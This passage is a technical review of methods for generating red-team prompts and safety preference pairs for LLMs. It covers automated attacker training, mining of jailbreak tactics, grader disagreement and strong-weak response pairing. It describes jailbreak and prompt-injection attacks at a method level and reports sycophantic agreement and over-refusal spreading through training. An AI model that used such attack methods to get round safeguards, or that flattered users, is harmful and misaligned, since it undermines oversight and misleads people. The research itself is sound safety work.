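Covering behaviours evenly introduces its own bias, because a rare behaviour gets as many questions as a common or deadly one. The coverage is also even only within each category, with about 115 questions per descriptor in "harm and safety" and about 33 in "bias and fairness". The wording may be less varied than the topics, since the program prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with examples from Anthropic's human-written attacks and added each new batch of questions to the pool of examples.

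HARM also continues the conversation after the first question. Perez and colleagues had found that offensive replies became more common as adversarial conversations went on. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to imitate the human side of Anthropic's red-team conversations. It then proposed several follow-ups at each turn, and they trained it further on the ones that drew the replies a reward model scored as least safe. Over five turns, the average safety scores of four of the six target models fell steadily. After its extra training, the red-team model also got three fairly resistant models to switch from safe to unsafe replies more often. This method explores conversations in more depth than single questions do, but it brings back the habits of the human red-teamers it imitates.

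To turn the questions into training data, the researchers sampled 24,250 of them evenly and kept the 3,808 on which Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, scored below 3 out of 5 for safety. This filter probably made the coverage less even. Zephyr averaged 66 out of 100 on crime and 84 on both bias and misinformation, so crime questions were more likely to be kept.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the chosen responses, and the researchers retrained Zephyr with DPO on these pairs and about 62,000 general ones. The retrained model was much safer on two outside test sets, but it refused 16.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2.8%. Every added pair had an unsafe answer on the rejected side, so the new data included almost no examples in which the rejected response was a refusal.

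### Improving the attacker and target in rounds

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the target model learns to resist it, so *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) updated both the attacker and the target over three rounds. Both started from Llama-3-8B. The attacker first trained on about 16,000 prompts that combined kinds of harm with styles of attack. The target first trained to follow instructions, without any safety training.

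In each round, the attacker received 5,000 sets of three example prompts and wrote five new prompts for each set. The target answered every new prompt five times, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, graded the answers. The researchers then built two kinds of pairs for DPO:

- For the attacker, a prompt that drew an unsafe answer was chosen over one that did not. Each round produced about 4,800 of these pairs.
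- For the target, a safe answer was chosen over an unsafe answer to the same prompt. The researchers used 2,000 of these pairs per round, mixed with 7,000 or 14,000 pairs of general data.

The target's pairs are ordinary safety preference pairs. A prompt yields one only if the target's five answers to it include both a safe and an unsafe one. If each answer is unsafe with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, which is 94% when p is 0.5 but only 23% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. The dataset therefore favours prompts on which the target is inconsistent. Attacks that almost always work often produce no pair, even though they are arguably the most important to fix.

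Diao and colleagues tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target.

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The original attacker succeeds against the final target only 3.1% of the time, but the newest attacker still succeeds 74.0% of the time. A dataset's age therefore matters as much as its size, and a low success rate on old prompts may show only that the target has learned those prompts. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts stayed roughly stable over the three rounds.

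The evidence that the attacks stayed diverse is weaker. Diao and colleagues compared prompts using sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and concluded that the updates made the prompts more diverse. But prompts pooled from all versions of the attacker had an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.42 for prompts from the original attacker alone, which suggests that diversity fell slightly.

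### Training both models as a game

Rounds leave each model facing an outdated opponent between updates. In AdvGame, which Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, introduced, the two models train at the same time and the preference pairs come into existence during training. A training step works like this:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless seed prompt and rewrites it in two ways.
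2. The target writes two answers to each rewrite.
3. A judge model compares the two answers. For a harmful seed, it prefers the one that better steers the user towards safe, related information. For a harmless seed, it prefers the more compliant one.
4. The judge also compares the two rewrites, with the preferences reversed. The attacker wins on harmful seeds when the target complies and on harmless seeds when the target avoids the request.

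The attacker's goal is not simply to make the target do badly, because it could then win by getting the target to write gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a useful answer. The judge also checks that each rewrite keeps the meaning of its seed, and a rewrite that fails this check can never beat one that passes. Without the check, the attacker could turn a harmful request into a harmless one and get credit when the target answered it.

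The researchers trained two open models and tested them on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with precomputed attacks, and on WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset that also supplied the seeds.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
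| Compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
| Compliance with XSTest's safe prompts | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |

Attack success fell sharply for both models. Llama also became much less willing to answer WildJailbreak's disguised but harmless prompts, even though half of the game's design rewards compliance with harmless requests. But its over-refusal fell on XSTest, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

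In further experiments with Qwen, the way the judge produced preferences mattered more than whether the attacker kept learning. When the attacker learned only the required format and did not improve, attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and barely changed on HarmBench. Replacing the pairwise judge with one that scored each answer separately raised the rates to 30.8% on WildJailbreak and 14.1% on HarmBench.

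AdvGame changes the wording of the seed prompts but not their subjects, so improving the rewrites doesn't add harms that the seeds lack. The pairs depend on the current state of both models, so developers must save them during training if they want to check them for bias later.

### How attackers become narrow

The "invisible" questions were an extreme case of a general problem. Rewarding an attacker for success does not train it to find a second method once it has a reliable one.

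Ordinary success rates don't show whether a method finds many different attacks or keeps repeating one. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the project that produced WildJailbreak, introduced a stricter measure. It gives a method 30 tries at each harmful request, records how often the method finds at least one, two, three, four and five distinct successful attacks, and averages the five rates. A method that finds exactly one distinct attack for every request scores 20%. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from human-written ones, had an ordinary success rate of 89.3% against the open model Vicuna-7B but scored 19.4% on this measure. WildTeaming's own method, which combines tactics taken from real conversations, had an ordinary success rate of 93.1% and scored 88.1% on the stricter measure.

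More recent attackers still have this problem. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues trained a small model at NVIDIA with reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of harm it had trained on, and from 20.9% to 29.4% on others. Its successful attacks were on average slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Adding a reward for diversity helped in some runs and made others collapse completely.

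Training against several targets seems more promising. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker trained mainly for prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in a web page or email to take control of an AI agent. Preliminary versions of the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when trained against a single target, but with many targets that resisted different attacks, it had to look for each one's weakness. Attacks found for one of nine targets did not always work on the other eight. OpenAI used the attacks in reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6, so this is evidence about producing prompts, not about preference pairs.

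In the same project, Wallace and colleagues also had to filter out successful attacks that weren't useful, such as those that already contained the forbidden content and only asked the target to translate or reformat it. They also rejected attacks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation. Without similar filters, a preference dataset will partly teach a reward model how to handle requests that no user would make.

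Few-shot generation produces a narrow range of prompts because the generator copies its examples. To prevent this, *SSP-Bench* (2026), a safety test set, instructs the generator to study existing prompts and AI incident reports without copying them, and to write direct requests of one to three sentences. The resulting prompts may cover varied topics, but they are uniform in length and style. Training pairs built from them would give a reward model little training on long or indirect requests.

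### Taking prompts from real conversations

Prompts from real users provide a check on those that models and paid workers invent. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of conversations with chatbots. It took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, then kept only the prompts that made Tulu2-7B, a lightly safety-trained model, give an answer that the classifier Llama Guard labeled harmful.

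This left about 16,850 prompts, in which GPT-4 identified 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics, or ways of getting around a model's safety training. Merging similar ones reduced these to 5,688 distinct tactics. The real prompts combined about six tactics each, compared with fewer than two in a sample from HH-RLHF. The older dataset therefore gives a reward model few examples of the disguised requests that users write.

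But the mined prompts aren't a representative sample of what users ask. Each had to pass the moderation tool, work on Tulu2-7B and meet Llama Guard's criteria. A prompt that failed on Tulu2-7B was dropped, even if it would have worked on other models.

Real requests are also unevenly distributed. *PurpCode* (2025), a project on safer code generation, sorted cybersecurity prompts into ten categories. Prompts from real conversations were heavily concentrated on intrusion techniques, while those from experts and language models were balanced. The real distribution reflects demand better, but the balanced one gives a reward model more examples of rare requests.

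*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that institutions in the Global North create most red-teaming datasets, and that harms to groups such as migrants and young people may go unexamined when no prompts reflect their experience. An attacker that learns from these datasets will probably miss the same harms.

### The grader's definition selects the data

All of these methods rely on a grader, and graders disagree about what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight common graders to the same outputs. For one kind of attack, they also had human labels for 1,040 answers, 48 of which were labeled harmful.

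If a developer kept every prompt whose answer a grader marked as harmful, four of these graders would produce quite different datasets.

| Grader | Harmful answers found, of 48 | Other answers marked harmful | Share of kept answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 13 | 45 | 22% |

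OpenAI's tool missed 35 harmful answers, 23 of which responded to requests for misinformation, a category the tool doesn't have. Most of the answers it wrongly marked as harmful were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. In a preference dataset, these correct refusals could end up on the rejected side. The human labels came from one researcher, so they aren't definitive, but the missing category is a gap under any labels. This gap may also have affected the prompts mined for WildTeaming, since an OpenAI moderation tool was used for the first selection.

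An example with invented numbers shows how such a gap grows. An attacker writes 1,000 prompts, of which 250 ask for misinformation and 750 involve other harms. The target gives harmful answers to 20% of the prompts in each group. The grader flags only 10% of the harmful answers containing misinformation, compared with 80% of the other harmful answers, and it never flags a harmless answer.

| Stage | Misinformation | Other harms | Misinformation's share |
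|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate prompts | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| Prompts that draw a harmful answer | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Prompts the grader keeps | 5 | 120 | 4% |
| Prompts kept in a second round | about 1 | about 154 | 0.5% |

In the second round, the attacker imitates the kept prompts, so only 4% of its 1,000 new candidates concern misinformation. The grader is eight times as likely to catch other harms, so each round divides the ratio of misinformation to other harms by eight. After two rounds, almost none of the kept prompts concern misinformation, although the target handles it as badly as before.

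Now suppose that training on the first-round prompts cuts the target's failure rate on other harms from 20% to 5% but leaves misinformation at 20%. On 1,000 new prompts with the original mix, the measured attack success rate falls from 12.5% to 3.5%, but the true rate is still 8.75%, down from 20%. Misinformation now accounts for 57% of the real failures but only 14% of the failures the grader detects.

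If the grader also labels the responses, as Llama Guard 2 does in SEAS, the harms it misses lead to wrong labels as well as missing prompts. The grader then labels a convincing false news story as safe. If another response to the same prompt contains a threat that the grader detects, the false story becomes the *chosen* response.

Some recent methods try to rely less on a single, fixed grader. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the grader alongside the attacker and target, using labels from a majority vote of several experts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses three safety judges to select difficult prompts. Using several judges can reduce random errors, but it won't recover a category that they all miss.

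Setting a quota for each category has limited benefit. In the example, keeping 40 misinformation prompts alongside the 120 others would take 2,000 misinformation candidates instead of 250. All 40 would also be of the kind the grader already recognises, which may be the crudest.

Wan and colleagues recommend checking a grader against a small set of human labels. When the grader is used to build a dataset, the labeled set should include prompts it discarded, sampled separately for each category. In the first round of the example, a reviewer reading the answers to 100 discarded misinformation prompts would expect to find about 18 harmful answers, compared with about 5 in 100 for the other harms.

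## Sampling the two responses from one model or from several

A red-team prompt needs two responses that differ in safety to form a preference pair. Developers can sample both responses from one model, sample them from models with different safety training, prefer a strong model's response to a weak one's, or collect responses from many models and have a scorer choose among them.

| Source of the responses | Contrast within a pair | Diversity | Cost |
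|---|---|---|---|
| Several samples from one model | Often small | Low | One model to run, plus a judge |
| Models with different safety training | Large on harmful prompts | Moderate | At least two models, with or without a judge |
| A strong model over a weak one | Large on average, but reversed for some prompts | Low, since two fixed styles recur | Two models and no judge |
| A pool of models with a scorer | Large, and adjustable by the scorer | High | Many models to run and every response to score |

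*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts several well-known datasets by the source of their responses. HH-RLHF's red-team pairs and BeaverTails each came mostly from one model. UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, has responses from four of 17 models for each prompt. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, the preferred response always comes from GPT-4 and the rejected one from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

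It can be hard to get one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt from a single model. In SEAS, prompts that consistently drew safe answers or consistently drew unsafe ones produced no pairs. A scorer that picks the best and worst of several samples always produces a pair, but both responses may be safe or both may be harmful.

A developer can avoid this problem by taking the rejected response from a helpful-only model and the chosen one from a safety-trained model. But the models will probably also differ in tone, length and formatting, and the safety-trained model may give the worse answer to a harmless prompt.

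Sampling from a pool of many models costs the most. For Tülu 3, an open model, the developers had many strong models respond to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o score the responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the scoring cost about $10,000. The paper's own recipe uses two small models and no scorer, and generating the responses takes about 6% as much computing.

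### On-policy and off-policy responses

A response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else. On-policy pairs contain the model's own mistakes, but an off-policy pair may reject a response the model would almost never write, and making that response even less likely changes little about the model's behaviour. DPO does not correct for this, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and every pair therefore begins with a score gap of 0 and the same gradient weight of 0.5, however unlikely its responses are.

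Training reward models on on-policy pairs makes sense for a similar reason, because they score the assistant's own responses. But the pairs go out of date as the assistant changes, which is why Anthropic's weekly updates to its online models were useful. The chosen response also can't be better than the assistant's best sample. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model that supplies its own candidates can pass its biases into the preference data and the reward model.

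### A comparison of seven recipes

Wang and colleagues compared response sources directly. They fine-tuned each of six open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. Then they built seven preference datasets for each model from the same 10,000 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained on each dataset with DPO.

For the safety test, each trained model answered 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. In the table, "own" means a response from the model being trained, and the last column is a simple average over the six models.

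| How the pairs were built | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over own | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o over own | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Larger model over own | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Pool of the six models, reward model picks | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
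| Pool of all eleven models, reward model picks | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Own responses only, reward model picks | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The pool of eleven adds GPT-4o and four larger models to the six. Every model tested had its lowest attack success rate with its own responses and its highest rates with the three direct pairings. Results were similar with prompts from HH-RLHF instead.

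The recipes hardly differed in their effect on general ability. With pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five standard benchmarks varied by no more than about 2 points across recipes. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would have seen no reason to avoid using GPT-4o's responses as the preferred ones.

### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

Wang and colleagues think that pairing responses from different models lets a model trained on them learn superficial differences between the chosen and rejected responses. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. When the chosen response came from GPT-4o, the classifier's scores clustered near 1 for chosen responses and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more when both responses came from the same model.

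The DPO loss followed the same pattern. It fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, but stayed fairly high and fell slowly with self-generated pairs. A pair with a loss of 0.02 has a gradient weight of only about 0.02, so once the model can tell the sources apart, it learns almost nothing more about safety from the pairs.

Across models and recipes, attack success was lowest when the classifier had moderate difficulty separating the two responses in a pair. Results were poor when the responses were very easy to separate, and also when the classifier could barely separate them, perhaps because those pairs had weak or inconsistent labels.

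High separability can come from the quality the developers want, as when every chosen response is a thoughtful refusal and every rejected one gives dangerous instructions. So a classifier that separates the two can serve as a warning, but someone still has to find out which features it uses.

The researchers tried to find the features by removing three candidates from the pairs that preferred human-chosen responses. Attack success started at 0.51.

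| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Match the average length of chosen and rejected responses | 0.49 |
| Remove formatting artefacts, such as stray speaker labels | 0.60 |
| Keep only pairs with equal relevance scores from GPT-4 | 0.53 |

None of these controls helped, and with 100 test prompts even the rise to 0.60 could be chance. But their failure is weak evidence against shortcuts. The length control matched only the averages, so length could still predict the label in many individual pairs. The researchers also applied each control separately, so if length, formatting and vocabulary all reveal the source, removing one leaves the other two.

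### Wrong labels could explain much of the gap

Unlike the self-generated pairs, the three direct pairings mix sources, and nobody checks that the chosen response is safer. The trained models had already seen 50,000 safety examples, so some of their own responses were probably sound refusals. A human-chosen response may only be the less harmful of two bad ones. Preferring such a response to a sound refusal would train the model to refuse less.

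The original human-labelled pairs have the same chosen responses as the pairs in the first row of the table but different rejected responses, and their average attack success is 0.26, compared with 0.57 for the first row. Both responses in the human-labelled pairs are off-policy, so off-policy responses cannot be the main problem. The higher attack success seems to come from always using the model's own response as the rejected one, whether because this reveals the source or because the labels are often wrong.

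Having a reward model choose between GPT-4o's response and one from the model being trained could help distinguish between these two explanations. Wang and colleagues describe versions of the direct pairings that do this, but the results table omits them.

Only the two pools and the self-generated pairs use the same kind of selection. The gaps between them are much smaller, with averages of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.14. The larger pool did better than the smaller one for four of the six models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more sources are worse.

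Some of these gaps are also too small to trust individually. A rate of 30% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the 3-point gap between self-generated pairs and the larger pool for Qwen2-7B is weak evidence. The 15-point gap for Llama-2-7B is stronger evidence. Self-generated pairs did better in all six comparisons, so their advantage is probably real on this test, but its size is uncertain.

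The ranking also depends on the measure. When Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked a stock refusal phrase, pairs from the pool of eleven beat self-generated pairs for five models and tied for the sixth. For Mistral-7B v0.3, the attack success rate was 12% with pooled pairs and 68% with self-generated pairs. This measure of harm is crude because it misses refusals in unusual wording, and GPT-4o's grades are more believable. But the difference suggests that pooled pairs may teach a model to refuse in stock phrases, while self-generated pairs may not.

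The study did not test for over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would have looked perfectly safe. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that marking another model's response as preferred without checking it is a bad way to teach safety. The case against using pools of carefully scored responses is much weaker.

### Preferring the stronger model without a judge

Strong-weak pairing did badly in that comparison, but Geng and colleagues defend a version of it. Their *delta learning hypothesis* is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes.

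One experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |

A difference of one heading between the chosen and rejected responses made the model turn nearly every word into a heading. This supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests a risk for safety pairs. If chosen responses are only slightly more apologetic than rejected ones, DPO may make the model far more apologetic than either.

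In a realistic training setup, Geng and colleagues started with Tülu 3 before its preference training and trained it on pairs that preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's response to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. Its average over 11 general benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 achieved with Tülu 3's expensive set of judged pairs. GPT-4o rated the larger model's response as better in 80.5% of pairs. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, larger quality gaps helped up to about 0.55 on a 5-point scale, after which the benefit levelled off. Training on pairs that preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse.

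The safety results were less encouraging. The table gives average scores for refusing unsafe requests and resisting jailbreaks; higher is better. The last two columns show how well the models that wrote the responses resist jailbreaks themselves.

| Training data | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Chosen model's own resistance | Rejected model's own resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
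| None (starting model) | 96.2 | 90.1 | – | – |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 71.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pool | 95.6 | 79.1 | – | – |

Geng and colleagues conjecture that the first Qwen pairing did badly because the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one. The larger model is better at mathematics but worse at resisting jailbreaks, and each pair has only one label.

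This explanation is incomplete. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, yet the model trained to prefer its responses still lost 8 points. The researchers suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, gave the models too few useful contrasts about safety. Refusal of plainly unsafe requests barely changed, so a test limited to those would have missed the drop.

### How Olmo 3 used strong-weak pairs

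The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning at scale to train Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the developers labeled responses from Qwen3 32B as preferred over responses from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts, about 12,000 of them from safety datasets. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they did this because further training to imitate the 32B model's responses made Olmo worse, while pairing the same responses with much weaker ones made it better, and because there were too few open reasoning models to form a good pool to sample from.

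For the version that answers directly, the developers combined strong-weak pairs with pairs of responses from a pool of models, judged by GPT-4.1, and found that the two kinds complemented each other. They noticed that preference data often favors wordy answers and took steps to reduce this length bias. About 27,000 of the 260,000 prompts came from safety datasets.

Safety scores changed little during this stage. They rose from 89.5 to 89.9 for the 7B direct model and fell from 92.1 to 88.9 for the 32B one, while both reasoning models improved by 2 points or less. Strong-weak pairs therefore don't necessarily ruin safety. But the scores reflect the whole mixture, which included many prompts unrelated to safety, so they can't show whether the safety pairs themselves helped.

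### What a reward model learns when the source decides the label

Wang and Geng and their colleagues mostly trained assistants with DPO, but a short derivation shows what the same pairs would teach a reward model. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. For a given prompt, p_C(y) and p_R(y) are their probabilities of writing response y. If someone shows us two responses in random order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y₁ is the chosen one:

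P(y₁ chosen) = p_C(y₁)·p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁)·p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂)·p_R(y₁)]

Dividing the top and bottom by the first product turns this into

P(y₁ chosen) = σ( ln[p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)] − ln[p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward r(y) = ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) identifies the same log-ratio as the reward that best explains such labels. A reward model that fits the pairs perfectly therefore scores how much more likely C is than R to have written a response. Safety affects this score only to the extent that the two models differ in safety, and their other differences affect it too.

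Suppose C opens 40% of its responses to harmful prompts with an apology and R only 5%. If the models are otherwise identical, a response that opens with an apology scores ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08, and one that doesn't scores ln(0.60/0.95) = −0.46. The apology therefore adds about 2.5 points, slightly more than the 2 points that refusal wording added in the two-feature example.

When both responses come from one model and a scorer picks between them, the systematic differences between the chosen and rejected responses reflect whatever the scorer rewards. The reward model can still inherit the scorer's biases, but it doesn't learn the difference between two models' styles.

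Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single surface feature predicts the label in a fixed pairing. Imagine guessing that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and tossing a coin if both or neither have it. If the feature appears in a share p_C of C's responses and p_R of R's, and is more common in C's, then

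accuracy = ½ + ½(p_C − p_R)

A feature in 80% of C's responses and 30% of R's predicts the label 75% of the time. An overall average can hide such a shortcut. If C uses lists 60 points more often than R on harmful prompts and 60 points less often on an equal number of harmless ones, lists look uninformative across the whole dataset. But a reward model that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones can use lists to predict the label 80% of the time.

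The researchers tested fixed pairings on a dataset originally built with many models and an AI judge. They kept the prompts but replaced each pair of responses with one from a larger model and one from a smaller model in the same family. Across four general benchmarks, the original data raised a small OLMo 2 model's average score by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairings lowered it by 0.1. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of pairs from Qwen models and 87% from Gemma models, compared with 55% in the original data.

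Pairs from OLMo models had almost no length difference but still gave poor results. In answers to mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues found that formatting alone could distinguish chosen from rejected responses. A classifier given 11 style features, excluding length, scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. None of the benchmarks measured safety, but the formula applies to any feature, including refusal wording.

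### Traits that no single pair reveals

Strong-weak pairs can also transfer behaviour that doesn't appear in the data. Blank and colleagues studied *sycophantic agreement*, where a model answers a factual question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. Its rate in Olmo 3's 7B direct model rose from 12% to 32% during DPO.

The researchers traced most of the increase to the strong-weak pairs. Training on those pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairings, the log of the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate, as we would expect from the log-ratio reward.

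Reading the pairs would not have exposed this behaviour. Only 11 conversations in the dataset contained a factual correction by the user, and none of them showed it. Agreement with the user was about as common in rejected responses (6.4%) as in chosen ones (5.9%). Blank and colleagues also tried filtering, but removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce its rate. The trait seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

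Judged pairs from a pool of 23 models raised sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did. They probably still raised it because more capable models tend to be more sycophantic, and a judge often prefers their responses. Sycophancy isn't the kind of safety failure red-teamers look for, but weakness to jailbreaks may spread in the same way, as Geng and colleagues suspected of their Qwen pairs. Developers should therefore inspect the responses and also test the safety of the models that write them.

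### What pooling fixes

When responses come from a pool of models, the same model can write the chosen response for one prompt and the rejected response for another, so its style predicts the label less well. Curci and colleagues tested this without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores, and for each prompt preferred a response from a higher tier to one from a lower tier. Compared with fixed pairings, this increased the average gain for three of four trained models, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B. The gains were still well below those from the judged pool, so using more models doesn't replace checking the responses.

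Wu, Zhao and colleagues (October 2026) built *ContraSafe-VL*, a safety dataset for models that read both images and text. For each of 53,101 prompts, they collected one response from each of nine models, partly to avoid relying on one model's style. They trained separate reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness and combined the two scores. They used the response with the highest combined score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other eight.

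Picking at random reduces the contrast in some pairs. In one pair out of eight, on average, the rejected response is the runner-up, which may be perfectly safe. But random picking trains the reward model on some close comparisons as well as obvious ones.

Training on ContraSafe-VL raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average safety score from 71.5 to 96.9, ahead of the same model trained on four other preference datasets. The trained model refused 6.3% of harmless prompts with sensitive images. Strong safety results are therefore possible with responses sampled from many models. But the pool's own contribution is unknown, because the training also used pairs of images that change whether a request is safe, and Wu and colleagues didn't compare the pool with samples from a single model.

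A scored pool can also have nearly the same effect as a fixed pairing if one model usually wins. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of nine models writes the best response to 60% of prompts. On the other 40%, it has a one-in-eight chance of being randomly picked as the rejected response, which adds 5% of all prompts. It then appears in 65% of pairs and is the chosen response in 92% of those, so its habits predict the label almost as well as if the developers had always preferred it.

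Developers can check for this by counting how often each model supplies the chosen response and how often it supplies the rejected one. Balancing the counts would mean discarding most of the pairs that the dominant model wins. Developers could instead sample several responses from every model and pair only responses from the same model. This would keep some diversity across the dataset, and the two responses in a pair would always share a source. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Curci and colleagues tested this method.

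## Prompting one model for a good answer and a bad one

Two responses sampled from the same model share its style, but they may be too alike to label reliably. To make them differ more, developers can prompt the model once for a good answer and once for a bad one. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) called their version reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (*RLCD*). The pair is labeled by construction, meaning that the response to the good instruction automatically becomes the chosen one and nobody compares the two.

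### From one prompt to a labelled pair

Yang and colleagues started with base LLaMA models, which had no safety training, and just over 40,000 conversations based on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Each conversation went through four steps:

1. A program makes two versions of the prompt by inserting a short description just before the assistant's next reply. The positive version might ask for a "harmless, helpful response" and the negative version for a "harmful, unhelpful response".
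2. The model writes one response to each version.
3. The program marks the response to the positive version as chosen and the other as rejected, without checking either.
4. The reward model trains on both responses with the original prompt. It never sees the descriptions, which would give away the label.

Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual. The researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness and picked one pair at random each time. To increase the contrast, they also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns.

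### Two rules for the prompts

The two prompts should differ strongly in the intended attribute but otherwise be worded as similarly as possible.

The log-ratio from the strong-weak pairs explains the second rule. Here one model with two prompts takes the place of two models, so a reward model that fits the pairs perfectly learns

r(y) = ln[π(y|positive prompt) / π(y|negative prompt)]

Yang and colleagues found that mentioning politeness in the descriptions introduced an unwanted difference into this score. During training, the model quickly learned to raise its reward by opening most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". They removed many of these mentions, and they advise prioritizing the second rule over the first because even a small hint in the prompt had a large effect.

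Similarly worded pairs can still differ in more than one attribute. One of their pairs contrasts a "helpful, honest, inoffensive response" with an "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response". A reward model can't learn from such a pair how much of the preference is due to honesty and how much to inoffensiveness.

But when the researchers used narrower descriptions that mentioned only harmlessness or something close to it, the trained assistant often gave replies that had nothing to do with the conversation. An irrelevant reply is harmless, so these pairs didn't train the reward model to penalise it.

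### Why an unchecked label can beat a judge

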